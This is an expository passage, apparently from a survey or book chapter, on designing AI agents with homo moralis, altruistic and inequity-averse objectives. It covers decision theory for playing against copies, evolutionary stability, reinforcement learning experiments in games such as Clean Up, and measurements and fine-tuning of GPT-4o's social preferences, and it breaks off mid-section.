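An agent that cares only about its own principal's payoff may also maximise the *homo moralis* formula. Suppose it meets a copy of itself with probability p and otherwise an outsider that plays y. If it assumes that whatever strategy x it chooses, the copy will choose too, its expected payoff is

(1 − p)π(x, y) + pπ(x, x)

This is *homo moralis* with κ = p, although the agent has no moral concern and nothing has evolved. If outsiders defect in the running dilemma and p = 1/2, cooperating earns (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and defecting earns 3.

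Decision theories differ on whether the agent may make that assumption. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. The agent's act does not affect the copy's choice, so the agent must hold the copy's strategy fixed while comparing its own options, and defecting is then better whatever that strategy is. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one had performed it. It allows the assumption because choosing to cooperate is excellent evidence that an exact copy cooperates. Functional decision theory also allows it, because under that theory the agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the copy.

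The two theories that accept the step can still lead to different weights. Two models trained on similar data may tend to make the same choices without running the same procedure. An evidential agent would count that correlation and might behave as if κ were above p. A functional agent would count it only to the extent that the models' procedures are the same.

The designer does not have to take sides. Writing the program causes all its copies to behave as they do, so even causal decision theory tells her to consider what happens when two of them meet. If she wants to maximise the average payoff of the principals her agents serve, and outsiders will play y whatever her agents do, she should have her agents maximise the formula with κ = p and y as the strategy of the outsiders alone. An ordinary *homo moralis* agent forecasts the behaviour of all its opponents, and if that forecast includes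 its copies, the agent counts them twice. In the example with defecting outsiders, it would then cooperate with probability 0.8 instead of 1, and its principals would average 3.48 instead of 3.5.

Market share matters in this argument, though not in the theorem. In the earlier example, a model has 40 per cent of a market in which agents meet at random. If all the other agents defect, the developer does best by having her agents cooperate three times in four, which earns their principals 3.225 on average instead of the 3 they would earn if her agents defected too. But the other agents' principals then average 4.2, so if firms copy whichever agents earn most, they will copy the defectors. The evolutionary weight is therefore 0, while the weight that serves the developer's customers best is 0.4. The two differ because evolution favours agents that earn more than others, whereas the developer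 wants her customers to earn more than they otherwise would.

### Altruists with the same weight

The theorem determines how a stable type behaves, but several objectives may lead to the same behavior. In the running dilemma, altruists with α = 1/2 have the same mixed equilibrium as *homo moralis* agents with κ = 1/2, so rare mutants that do worse against one type also do worse against the other. When σ is below 1/4, selfish agents always defect, as do *homo moralis* agents with κ = σ, and Alger and Weibull note that selfishness is not unstable in this range.

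*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives games in which altruists are stable and *homo moralis* is not. It first shows a small gap in the theorem. In one game, residents with κ = σ = 1/2 earn 3.75, while mutants that randomise between two slightly different levels of effort earn 3.7512. The theorem still holds if mutants must have concave utility functions, which rules out mutants of this kind.

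The larger problem arises when residents also randomise. Suppose two agents try to solve a problem and only the better result counts, so that each earns 4 times the greater effort minus the square of its own effort. At σ = 1/2, *homo moralis* residents choose an effort at random between 1 and 2 and earn 4.33. Mutants that choose 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability earn 4.75 and invade. The residents evaluate each effort by imagining that the other agent exerts the same effort, which would be wasteful. When two mutants actually meet, they draw their efforts separately and often choose different ones. Altruists with α = 1/2 spread their efforts between 0 and 3 and earn 5, and no mutant committed to a single effort can invade them.

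A designer can correct this by having *homo moralis* evaluate probabilities instead of single actions, as it does in the running dilemma. But *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* proves that every equilibrium between such corrected agents is also an equilibrium between altruists with α = σ. Altruists also have equilibria that the corrected agents would not play, and in these they are open to invasion.

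Altruists also do better if a signal tells the two agents who should work harder. At σ = 1/2, *homo moralis* residents then exert efforts of 1 and 2, although the lower effort contributes nothing. They earn 5.5 on average, while altruist mutants with α = 1/2 earn 6.5. Altruist residents exert 0 and 3 and earn 7.5, more than the 6.5 that *homo moralis* mutants would earn among them. *Homo moralis* could avoid the wasted effort if it evaluated a plan for both roles at once, because efforts of 0 and 3 would then be an equilibrium for it too.

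These results support the weight σ more firmly than they support either objective. They also allow for drift. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in the games that agents currently play, one can replace the other by chance. The difference may matter only later, when agents play a new game or when a different mutant can invade the replacement.

### When agents can see each other's objectives

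The theorem assumes that no agent knows the objective of the agent it faces. If objectives are visible, an agent can gain by having one that changes how others treat it, and which objective helps depends on the game. In ultimatum bargaining, for example, a responder can get better offers if proposers know that it dislikes unequal splits.

Two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 1 minus their total output. If both are selfish, each produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. Now one firm delegates its output decision to an agent with α = −1/2, which gives up some of its own profit to reduce its rival's. If the rival knows this, it expects high output and cuts its own to 0.29, and the spiteful agent produces 0.43 and earns 0.122. If the rival does not know, it keeps producing 1/3, and the spiteful agent earns only 0.104.

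If the firms instead compete on price, each sells 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Two selfish firms charge 1 and earn 1 each. An altruist with α = 1/2 charges 1.4 if its selfish rival knows its objective, because the rival responds by raising its own price to 1.2. The altruist then earns 1.12, although its rival earns 1.44. If the rival does not know the objective, the altruist charges 1.25 and earns 0.94. Agents meet at random in both examples, so σ is 0 and the theorem would have favoured selfishness.

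Helmut Bester and Werner Güth found in 1998 that whether altruism survives among players who know each other's preferences depends on the type of game. Altruism helps when one player doing more of something makes the other want to do more of it too, as with prices, and hurts when it makes the other want to do less, as with output. In 2007 Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed that evolution usually favours something other than selfishness when preferences are visible, a result Alger and Weibull call particularly general. Alger and Weibull studied visible preferences combined with assortativity in 2010 and 2012. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* summarises the later work as finding that the stable degree of altruism then depends on σ and on the type of game. That analysis compares only different degrees of altruism and spite, so it does not show how *homo moralis* would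 fare.

An artificial agent's objective could be visible to other agents or hidden from them. A developer can publish its agent's code, which few people could do with their own preferences, but it can also publish one objective and deploy another. Publishing therefore only helps if other agents can verify that the published objective is the one deployed. Where they can, a weight derived from σ alone is no longer the stable one.

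### When assortativity changes

Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given. In *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, Newton (2014) lets assortativity evolve too and finds that their main result fails. Behaviour is then unstable if it is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs or not Pareto efficient. In the running dilemma, this rules out everything that two players of the same type could do, because mutual defection is inefficient and anything else is not a Nash equilibrium.

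A population of defectors can be invaded by mutants that cooperate and seek each other out, since these mutants earn nearly 5 while the defectors earn 3. Once cooperators are common, new mutants can profit by defecting and avoiding each other. Newton's result implies that such a population could not settle on any degree of morality.

In *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, Nax and Rigos (2015) also let matching and cooperation evolve together, and find that assortativity tends to become either complete or absent. The theorem would then give κ = 1 for complete assortativity and κ = 0 for none.

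For software agents, someone often decides how matching works. A company that runs a marketplace for agents can pair those from the same developer or keep them apart, and a developer can have its agents refuse to deal with certain others. If these decisions respond to profits, Newton's objection applies in full. If a regulator or a fixed protocol determines the matching, σ is fixed and the original theorem applies better.

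### Larger groups and local competition

With more than two players, σ alone does not determine the stable type. Suppose three agents each decide whether to pay 1 towards a project that gives everyone 3 if all three pay and nothing otherwise. Residents never pay. Mutants always pay, and each of a mutant's two partners is also a mutant with probability 1/2. If the partners' types are independent, all three agents are mutants with probability 1/4, and a mutant averages 3/4 − 1 = −0.25. If the two partners always have the same type, all three are mutants with probability 1/2, and a mutant averages 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Residents earn 0, so the mutants die out in the first case and spread in the second. Alger and Weibull later extended their theorem to groups of any finite size, and the stable preferences still combine self-interest with Kantian morality. But to set the weights, a designer would have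 to know how often agents meet one copy of themselves, two copies and so on.

The theorem also assumes that agents compete for survival with the whole population. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* points out that many arrangements that bring similar individuals together to cooperate also make them compete with each other. Biologists call the result the cancellation effect. If competition is as assortative as cooperation, no departure from selfishness evolves, however high σ is.

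An extreme case shows how this could happen to software. Suppose a firm deploys agents in pairs, and after each job it replaces the lower earner with a copy of the higher earner. Two cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors earn 3 each, so the firm replaces no one in those pairs. In a mixed pair the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 2, so the firm copies the defector. Defection therefore spreads even if nearly all the pairs are of a single type. If the firm had instead compared all its agents with each other, the cooperators would have benefited from being paired together.

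### From "evolution favours it" to "build it"

Even where the stable type is partly moral, it may not produce the best results. At σ = 1/2 in the running dilemma, the stable population earns 4.56, while the unstable population of full cooperators earns 5. A designer who cares about results would prefer the full cooperators if she could maintain that population.

A designer could sometimes use a weight that is not evolutionarily stable. Selection among people's preferences happens without anyone's consent, but a firm can decide to keep using an agent that earns less than a rival would. This is harder when the rival's advantage is larger. Suppose that firms copy agents in proportion to their payoffs. At σ = 1/2, the best invader of a fully cooperative population earns 5.125 against 5, so while it is rare, its share grows by 2.5 per cent a round and doubles in about 28 rounds. At σ = 0, defectors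 earn 7 against 5, and their share doubles in about two rounds. An agreement among firms, or a small fine for defecting, might hold back the slower invasion but would have more trouble with the faster one.

Without such protection, an unstable objective could disappear faster among programs than among people. Firms can measure what their agents earn, and they can copy an agent without understanding its objective. Copying a program also takes little work compared with raising a child or teaching a class. A designer who wants her agent to last in such a market should therefore avoid a κ far above σ.

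How good that advice is depends on how firms measure success. In the theorem, π is whatever causes a type to multiply. If a firm keeps the agents that close the most deals, π is the number of deals, and the stable agent takes into account how many deals it would close if everyone acted as it does. It may close them on terms that are bad for the firm. Users who choose among agents would also exert selection pressure, which may favor different agents.

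Changing σ may be more useful than matching the weight to it. Raising σ from 1/2 to 2/3 in the running dilemma raises the stable population's payoff from 4.56 to 5, and the more cooperative objective then survives without protection. A company that runs a marketplace could raise σ by pairing agents from the same developer more often. The drawback is that an agent's best trading partner may run on a different model.

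A designer who accepts the theorem still does not get a single value of κ from it. Alger and Weibull conclude that someone who takes part in several kinds of interaction will have a separate degree of morality for each, for example high within the family and low in an anonymous market. Suppose a delivery firm's vehicles spend half their time at a depot, where they meet only each other, and half on roads, where they meet only strangers that defect. The theorem gives κ = 1 at the depot, where the vehicles earn 5 in the running dilemma, and κ = 0 on the road, where they earn 3, for an average of 4. If the designer instead used the average, κ = 1/2, everywhere, the vehicles would cooperate only two times in three at the depot and earn 4.56 there. On the road they would always cooperate with the defectors and earn 2, for an average of 3.28.

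## Training reinforcement learning agents on mixed rewards

A designer who has chosen an objective and a weight must still build an agent that pursues the objective. She can work out the best move in the running dilemma by hand, but not every decision of a vehicle that makes thousands an hour. Engineers often use reinforcement learning for such tasks. The agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

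If the reward is the principal's material payoff, the agent learns to be selfish. To train an altruist, the designer adds α times the others' payoffs to that reward and runs the same algorithm.

### What must be observable, and when to mix

The algorithm needs every agent's payoff during training, but not afterwards, when each agent acts on its own observations. The designer has access to all the payoffs in a simulator but may not have it elsewhere. For example, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that car makers have no reason to report their vehicles' objectives to one another.

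A learning agent maximises its long-run return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. With linear altruism, the designer can mix either the payoffs at every step or the long-run returns, because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums. With other objectives, the two methods can give different results. Suppose two agents play the running dilemma twice and have the logarithmic objective with α = 1, which ranks outcomes by the product of the two payoffs. The agents could take turns at defecting, or the same agent could defect both times. If the designer takes logarithms in each round, both patterns give a product of 14 every round, so the agents have no reason to prefer taking turns. If she adds up each principal's payoffs first, taking turns gives 9 × 9 = 81, since each principal earns 7 once and 2 once, while one-sided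 defection gives 14 × 4 = 56. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the logarithm to each agent's expected long-run return.

### Stag hunts, inequity aversion and social value orientation

In 2017 Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer reported that agents that add others' rewards to their own solve a family of stag hunts better than selfish agents do. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. If both agents start by choosing at random, each meets a stag hunter half the time. A selfish agent then earns an average of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so it learns to hunt hare. If each agent adds the other's payoff to its own at full weight, the averages become 5.5 for stag and 4.5 for hare, so both learn to hunt stag. Hunting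 stag together was already an equilibrium for selfish agents, so altruism here changes which equilibrium the agents reach.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues penalised agents for earning more or less than the others. They compared running totals, in which older rewards count for progressively less, because rewards from a single step are a poor guide to who is ahead. They also introduced Clean Up, a game that later researchers have used heavily. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river, and cleaning the river earns no reward. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent averse to being ahead has a reason to do its share of the cleaning, whereas one averse to being behind has a reason to punish agents that take more.

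McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation as a target angle for how rewards should be divided. The agent computes the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by its own. It then subtracts w times the gap between this angle and its target from its own reward. A target of 45° means equal rewards, and a target of 90° means the others get everything. This differs from the linear form of social value orientation, in which α is the tangent of an angle.

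This objective behaves differently from altruism. In the running dilemma, an agent with a 45° target and a w of at least 3.9 (with angles in radians) cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, because matching the other agent's action gives both agents equal payoffs. The penalty depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so it is the same for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation.

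McKee and colleagues trained agents in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, where a patch of apples never regrows once an agent eats the last one. Each game had five agents drawn from a population of 30. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around a mean. The table gives the group's average total reward after training.

| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
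|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch, but a mixed population did best in Clean Up by a wide margin. McKee and colleagues had chosen w to suit uniform altruists, so tuning does not explain the margin in Clean Up. The mixed population's mean target of 75° might explain it, because no uniform population had that target. At 45°, the only mean target that uniform and mixed populations shared, mixing made little difference.

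They also report that agents from mixed populations learned more general policies. In uniform populations with shared rewards, some agents gave up their own task and did the group's work, whoever else was playing. Researchers call this a form of the "lazy agent" problem. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) notes that agents that fail to adapt to new partners can miss opportunities to cooperate.

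### A fair objective in Clean Up

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up, each with its own neural networks and a view of only part of the map. They compared the logarithmic objective with total welfare, both at α = 1. By the end of training, the group with the logarithmic objective ate about 120 apples per episode and divided them more evenly than the group with total welfare, which ate about 40. In the total-welfare group, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. That group's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything, was near 0.8.

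Total welfare in this game is the number of apples eaten. Agents trained to maximise that number ended up eating a third as many apples as agents trained on a different objective, so the problem was the training rather than the objective. Under total welfare, most of an agent's reward has little to do with its own actions: if all seven agents eat equally, six-sevenths of each agent's reward comes from apples that others ate. Even an idle agent receives reward whenever another agent eats, which makes it hard for the algorithm to identify which of an agent's actions helped.

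The logarithmic objective weakens this effect. When a return changes slightly, its logarithm changes by about that amount divided by the return. One more apple therefore counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 as for an agent that expects 20. Gains to agents that are doing well have little effect on training, while an agent with a low return has a strong incentive to start harvesting.

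Xu and colleagues also varied α under the logarithmic objective. With their adaptation of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the group with α = 0.7 collected the most apples. The fully altruistic group collected the fewest and had the lowest equality, and the harvest also fell when α was as low as 0.2. With a second, less stable algorithm, α = 0.5 worked best. These values can't be derived from the thresholds for altruism, which determine whether cooperation lasts once agents have reached it, not whether they will learn it.

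The evidence comes from one game, in which apples grew back fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. Xu and colleagues have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that the theory behind PPO does not cover their modified version. The zero point of the payoff scale is again a problem, because an agent that never eats an apple has a return of zero.

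### Learning without seeing others' rewards

Mohamed and colleagues drop the requirement that agents know each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. It then applies this model to the other agents, estimating the reward it would have received in their place. For example, once it has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it estimates that another agent also receives 1 for eating one.

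Principals don't report their payoffs under this method, so they can't gain by exaggerating them. The agent compares payoffs between players by applying its own scale to everyone, much as *homo moralis* does when it imagines a lottery over roles. During training, the agent still has to see what the other agents observe and do, and rival manufacturers might also refuse to share that information.

The designer can add the estimates to the agent's reward, or leave the reward unchanged and use them to adjust how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action. Mohamed and colleagues tried both methods with three kinds of social preference: plain benevolence towards the others, social value orientation and inequity aversion. They tuned the settings on three training runs, then trained the chosen versions from scratch in eight more. For comparison, they trained selfish agents and agents that received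 the others' true rewards.

Their simplest game, Escape Room, has five agents in its main version. If at least three pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 each, a door opens and any agent standing at it earns 10. The best total is 17, from three pullers and two escapers. Very little altruism (α = 1/20) is enough to sustain this, because a puller that stops saves 1 but makes the others lose 20 in total. Discovering it is harder, since pulling alone benefits nobody. Selfish agents never learned to pull. The best self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents with the true rewards, but the same three pulled in every episode. When Mohamed and colleagues added a record of who had come out ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the pulling, but the total fell to about a quarter of the optimum.

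In Clean Up with five agents, the most productive group had plain benevolence and the true rewards. It ate 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest member got none, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. A group of self-referenced agents with inequity aversion ate about 12 per cent fewer apples, and each member ate about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues also score groups by a version of the geometric mean of returns, which falls towards zero if anyone gets nothing. On this measure, the more equal group scored 270 and the most productive group scored 70.

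Inequity aversion worked worse with the true rewards than with the estimates. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether. The self-referenced agents avoided this because their estimates also included what each agent could expect to earn next. But when agents saw only part of the map, they misjudged the others' future earnings, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Benevolent agents that used the estimates only to reinforce actions kept cooperating.

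The third game, Commons Harvest, requires seven agents to leave enough apples for the supply to regrow. Benevolent self-referenced agents earned twice as much in total as selfish ones. Benevolent agents with the true rewards earned even more, though nearly all the extra went to one agent. Inequity-averse agents with the true rewards ended at −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other with a beam that reduces its target's reward by 50.

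In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. The others could not detect this, since they assumed everyone valued apples as they did. They still cooperated, but the two that valued apples more ate no more than the rest. Agents that knew the true rewards did no better at directing apples to those who valued them most.

### Adjusting the gradient instead of the reward

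The mixed reward combines two aims before learning begins. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, keep them separate. Their algorithm, FCGrad, estimates two gradients for each agent: the change in its policy that would raise its own return fastest, and the change that would raise the group's average return fastest.

If the gradients of the agent's own return and the group's average return point in broadly the same direction, the algorithm follows a weighted average of them. If they conflict, it takes the gradient of whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other. Suppose the agent's own gradient is (1, 0), the group's is (−1, 1), and the agent is worse off than average. The adjusted gradient is then (0.5, 0.5). A small enough step in that direction raises the agent's return and leaves the group's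 average unchanged. If the agent is better off than average, the step instead raises the group's average without reducing the agent's own return.

Kim and Sycara prove that small steps of this kind never lower either return. They also prove that the two returns converge if conflicts keep recurring, though they admit this may not happen. The first proof covers a single agent's update, but in practice all the agents change their policies at once.

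This rule cannot solve the dilemma used as the running example. The agent's policy affects its own payoff and the average payoff only through its probability of cooperating. More cooperation always lowers the agent's own payoff and raises the average, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Removing the part of either gradient that harms the other objective leaves nothing, so two defectors keep defecting. The method needs games in which agents have several ways to help the group or themselves, including some that help one without harming the other.

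It also still requires the designer to set a weight β on the group's average when the gradients agree. Kim and Sycara used 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 in their three games, which correspond to α = 0.33, 0.37 and 0.5 for a linear objective. In their harvesting game, β values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best.

They tested the algorithm against six alternatives over four training runs. In Unfair Coins, two agents each earn 1 for any coin they take, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Of every 16 coins, 15 are green. In their versions of Clean Up and Harvest, two of the four agents start nearer the apples. The table shows the Gini coefficient for four of the methods.

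| Method | Unfair Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group average only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Fixed weight β throughout | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad was the fairest of these four in every game. Its average return roughly matched that of agents trained on the group average in Clean Up, and exceeded it in Harvest. But in the first two games, a fixed weight achieved most of the reduction in inequality, and the rule for conflicts added a smaller improvement. Inequity-averse agents were slightly more equal than FCGrad agents in Harvest (0.087), but they earned much less, and they failed to learn in Clean Up.

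### Checking how altruistic the trained agent is

Training an agent with a given α in its reward does not guarantee that it will behave accordingly, as the idle agents in Clean Up show. An observer could try to infer the weight by watching the same agents in different groups, as Villin and Dimitrakakis do. For example, a chef who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy passing them, or she may care about the colleague, who likes to cook. If she stops when paired with someone who gains nothing from cooking, altruism is the better explanation.

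They assume that each agent's reward is linear in its own and others' payoffs, that its altruism is the same towards everyone, and that agents know what the others value. They prove that an observer who sees only one group cannot fully recover the agents' own interests, even if she knows how altruistic each one is. For example, an agent that gains from delivering a dish may behave just like one that gets part of the gain earlier, for picking it up. In a game for n players, an observer who watches n + 1 agents, each in two groups, can recover every agent's altruism exactly and its own interests up to a constant. The agents must be in a slightly random equilibrium, and the game must unfold differently enough between each agent's two groups. The second condition is hard to verify in practice.

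Their preferred method for real data requires only that agents play near-optimally. It first estimates the agents' policies, then searches for rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. In tests on random three-player games with 512 states, on a scale where guessing gives an error of 1, its error in the altruism level was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. An alternative method that assumes equilibrium play depended much less on having several groups in these games, with errors of 0.040 for four groups and 0.059 for one, but it became less reliable with four players.

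In a second test, the researchers recorded simulated chefs who were all selfish or slightly spiteful, inferred what each chef valued, and built a partner whose altruism, α, they could set. As they raised α, the partner helped the chefs more, almost exactly as much as a partner given the chefs' true interests. A high α doesn't help others if the agent's estimate of their payoffs is wrong. A partner built with a competing method had a wrong estimate of what the chefs valued, so it failed to help as its altruism rose and sometimes did harm.

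A designer auditing her own agents this way would face some obstacles. The method needs a model of how the game works, and the kitchen had 3,420 states, so Villin and Dimitrakakis leave larger environments to future work. The method also infers what agents value by assuming that they pursue it competently. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents on total welfare, all with α = 1, but some were idle, and under that assumption an observer might conclude that the idle ones cared for nobody. An agent trained on the *homo moralis* formula could also look like an altruist, because the method has no term for Kantian preferences.

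### What training a Kantian term would require

None of the agents in these experiments learned from the payoff it would get if the others acted the same way. To train *homo moralis*, the designer would have to estimate this payoff, π(x, x), by having the policy play against copies of itself.

Ordinary self-play also uses copies, but it treats the copy as a fixed opponent. In the running dilemma, if an agent cooperates with probability x, cooperating slightly more changes its payoff by −(1 + x) per unit, so it learns to defect. The Kantian term applies the change to both copies, which changes the payoff by 3 − 2x per unit, and this is always positive. The agents can play the same games in both cases, but the Kantian algorithm credits the agent's payoff to its copy's actions as well as its own. In a symmetric game, this amounts to rewarding each copy with the sum of the two payoffs.

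She could therefore alternate between two kinds of training episode. The policy would play its actual opponents for its own payoff in a share 1 − κ of episodes, and a copy of itself for their combined payoff in the remaining share κ. At κ = 1/2, two agents trained this way, in small enough steps, would converge on cooperating two-thirds of the time, which is the equilibrium for *homo moralis* in this game.

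The designer already knows what her own copies earn, so this procedure does not require anyone else's payoffs, but she must put a copy in the other player's position. That is easy in a simulator or among a firm's own vehicles, but harder if the other player is a pedestrian. She must also rotate the copies through all the positions. In Kim and Sycara's version of Clean Up, an agent that always started beside the apples would never learn how its policy works out for an agent that starts beside the waste. With rotation, the copies can still divide the work, since a single policy can include the rule "clean if you start near the river".

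In larger groups, she could replace each other player with a copy of the agent with probability κ, and credit the agent's payoff to every copy's actions. Each action would then have only a small effect on the payoff credited to it. Xu and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty with total welfare, and the difficulty would grow with κ and group size.

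## Measuring and fine-tuning language models as homo moralis

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a Kantian agent. If the agent is a language model, the designer can also train it to imitate worked examples of Kantian choices. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They checked the result with a method economists had developed for estimating κ in people.

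### Telling Kantian morality apart from altruism

People may cooperate because they are altruistic, because they dislike unequal payoffs, or because they ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) tried to separate these motives in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*. They had people play three kinds of game for money and state what they expected others to do.

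The first was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The second was a trust game, in which an investor can either invest or leave both players with P. If she invests, the other player either returns money, so that both get R, or keeps it all, so that he gets T and the investor gets S. In the third, an ultimatum game, a proposer chooses between an equal split (R each) and an unequal one (T for herself, P for the responder). The responder can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with S.

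Each game had six sets of payoffs, making 18 situations. Participants chose a plan for both roles and guessed what percentage of the others would make each choice. The experimenters then drew one situation, assigned the roles by coin toss, and paid participants for their decisions in it. They drew another situation to pay for accurate guesses.

The guesses are what make κ measurable. Take the trust game with T = 80, R = 60, P = 30 and S = 20, and a participant who is deciding whether to return money. Returning it costs her 20 and gives the investor 40, so a linear altruist does it if α is at least 1/2, whatever she expects others to do. Someone who merely dislikes being ahead also has a fixed threshold. For *homo moralis*, the cost arises only if the other player invests, which she expects with probability p. The moral gain arises only if she would invest herself, since otherwise nobody invests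 in the imagined case where both follow her plan. If she would, returning the money raises the combined payoff in that case from 100 to 120, and she returns it when

20κ ≥ 20p(1 − κ), or κ ≥ p/(1 + p)

Participants guessed on average that 47 per cent would invest, which puts the threshold at 0.32. If they had expected everyone to invest, it would have been 1/2. A Kantian is therefore more willing to return money when she expects little investment, but has no Kantian reason to return it if she would not invest. Laslier showed that, with a lottery over roles, every shared-plan equilibrium of *homo moralis* is also an equilibrium for altruists. The test is still possible because people often expect others to behave differently from themselves.

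Van Leeuwen and Alger fit one utility function containing all these motives. With x for the participant's plan and ŷ for what she expects others to do, it is

u = (1 − κ)π(x, ŷ) + κπ(x, x) − e × (expected shortfall) − g × (expected lead)

The shortfall is how far she ends up behind the other player, and the lead is how far ahead. The weights e and g are often called envy and guilt. Plain altruism is the special case e = −g, in which she puts the same weight on the other's payoff whether she is ahead or behind. The method also allows for mistakes by making better plans more likely rather than certain, and a further parameter, λ, measures how noisy the choices are.

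Lu and colleagues reproduce estimates of κ = 0.10, e = 0.16 and g = 0.24 for the 112 participants taken together. Ignoring the small Kantian term, the average participant weighs the other's payoff at about a third of her own when she is ahead and gives it a small negative weight when she is behind. In the running dilemma, with outright choices, she would value cooperating with a cooperator at 5 and defecting at 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.24 × 5 = 5.4, and so narrowly prefer to defect.

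Individuals vary considerably around that average. In their 2023 working paper, van Leeuwen and Alger find that two or three types describe the participants well. People of every type have some Kantian concern, along with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or both.

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, instead compared six utility functions in what they call a horse race. Their participants also chose as both first and second mover, but stated their beliefs only about second movers' choices. According to the 2017 working-paper version, some functions explain the choices clearly better than others, even after allowing for the number of free parameters. Because this comparison treats morality and social preferences as rival explanations, it could miss people who have both, and Van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates suggest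 that most people do.

### GPT-4o before training

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 18 situations in 50 sessions, with each situation in a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model cooperated far more than people did. In the sequential dilemma, it cooperated 97 per cent of the time as first mover, compared with 30 per cent for people, and returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people.

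The payoffs had little effect on how often GPT-4o returned cooperation. It did so 90 per cent of the time in the dilemma where cooperation paid worst and 98 per cent in one where it paid best, compared with 15 and 50 per cent for people. The fitted utility function has κ = 0.05 and g = 0.61, so most of GPT-4o's cooperation appears in it as a strong dislike of being ahead. With these estimates, the utility in the running dilemma would be 5 for cooperating with a cooperator and about 3.7 for defecting against one.

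Lu and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as the model's true preferences, since an agent that follows a fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible" could also produce them. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023) describes an older experiment that included a check for this kind of problem. In December 2022, the researchers offered OpenAI models tokens that would pay for the use of AI services, first when nobody else was affected and then to divide with others. In the first task, the most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum in 92 per cent of trials. It then gave away a median of 30 per cent in the second, so its gifts were at least not a failure to follow the incentives. Three weaker models took the maximum less than a fifth of the time in the first task, which makes their gifts hard to interpret.

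Estimates of a model's preferences also depend partly on the wording of the instructions. Lu and colleagues rewrote the original instructions for a machine and told GPT-4o to maximise its points. With this version, it cooperated after a defection 2 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with the instructions that van Leeuwen and Alger had given to people.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models that reason before answering, behaved almost the opposite way. They cooperated in at most 2 per cent of cases in the sequential dilemma, never or almost never invested in the trust game, and accepted every offer in the ultimatum game. Part of the difference may come from the test's 20-character limit on answers, which gave GPT-4o no room to work through the payoffs. GPT-4o is several generations old by 2026, and a designer using a newer model cannot assume that it starts out too cooperative.

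Describing the objective in the prompt may not be a substitute for training. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a purely self-interested participant, it still returned cooperation every time, although defecting would have earned it more. When they told it to consider what would happen if the other player acted the same way, it cooperated 99 per cent of the time in both roles, much as it had before.

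### Training on solved games

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o to make two agents, a selfish one (which they call "rational") and a *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2. They used supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the answers it should give, with 400 examples for each agent.

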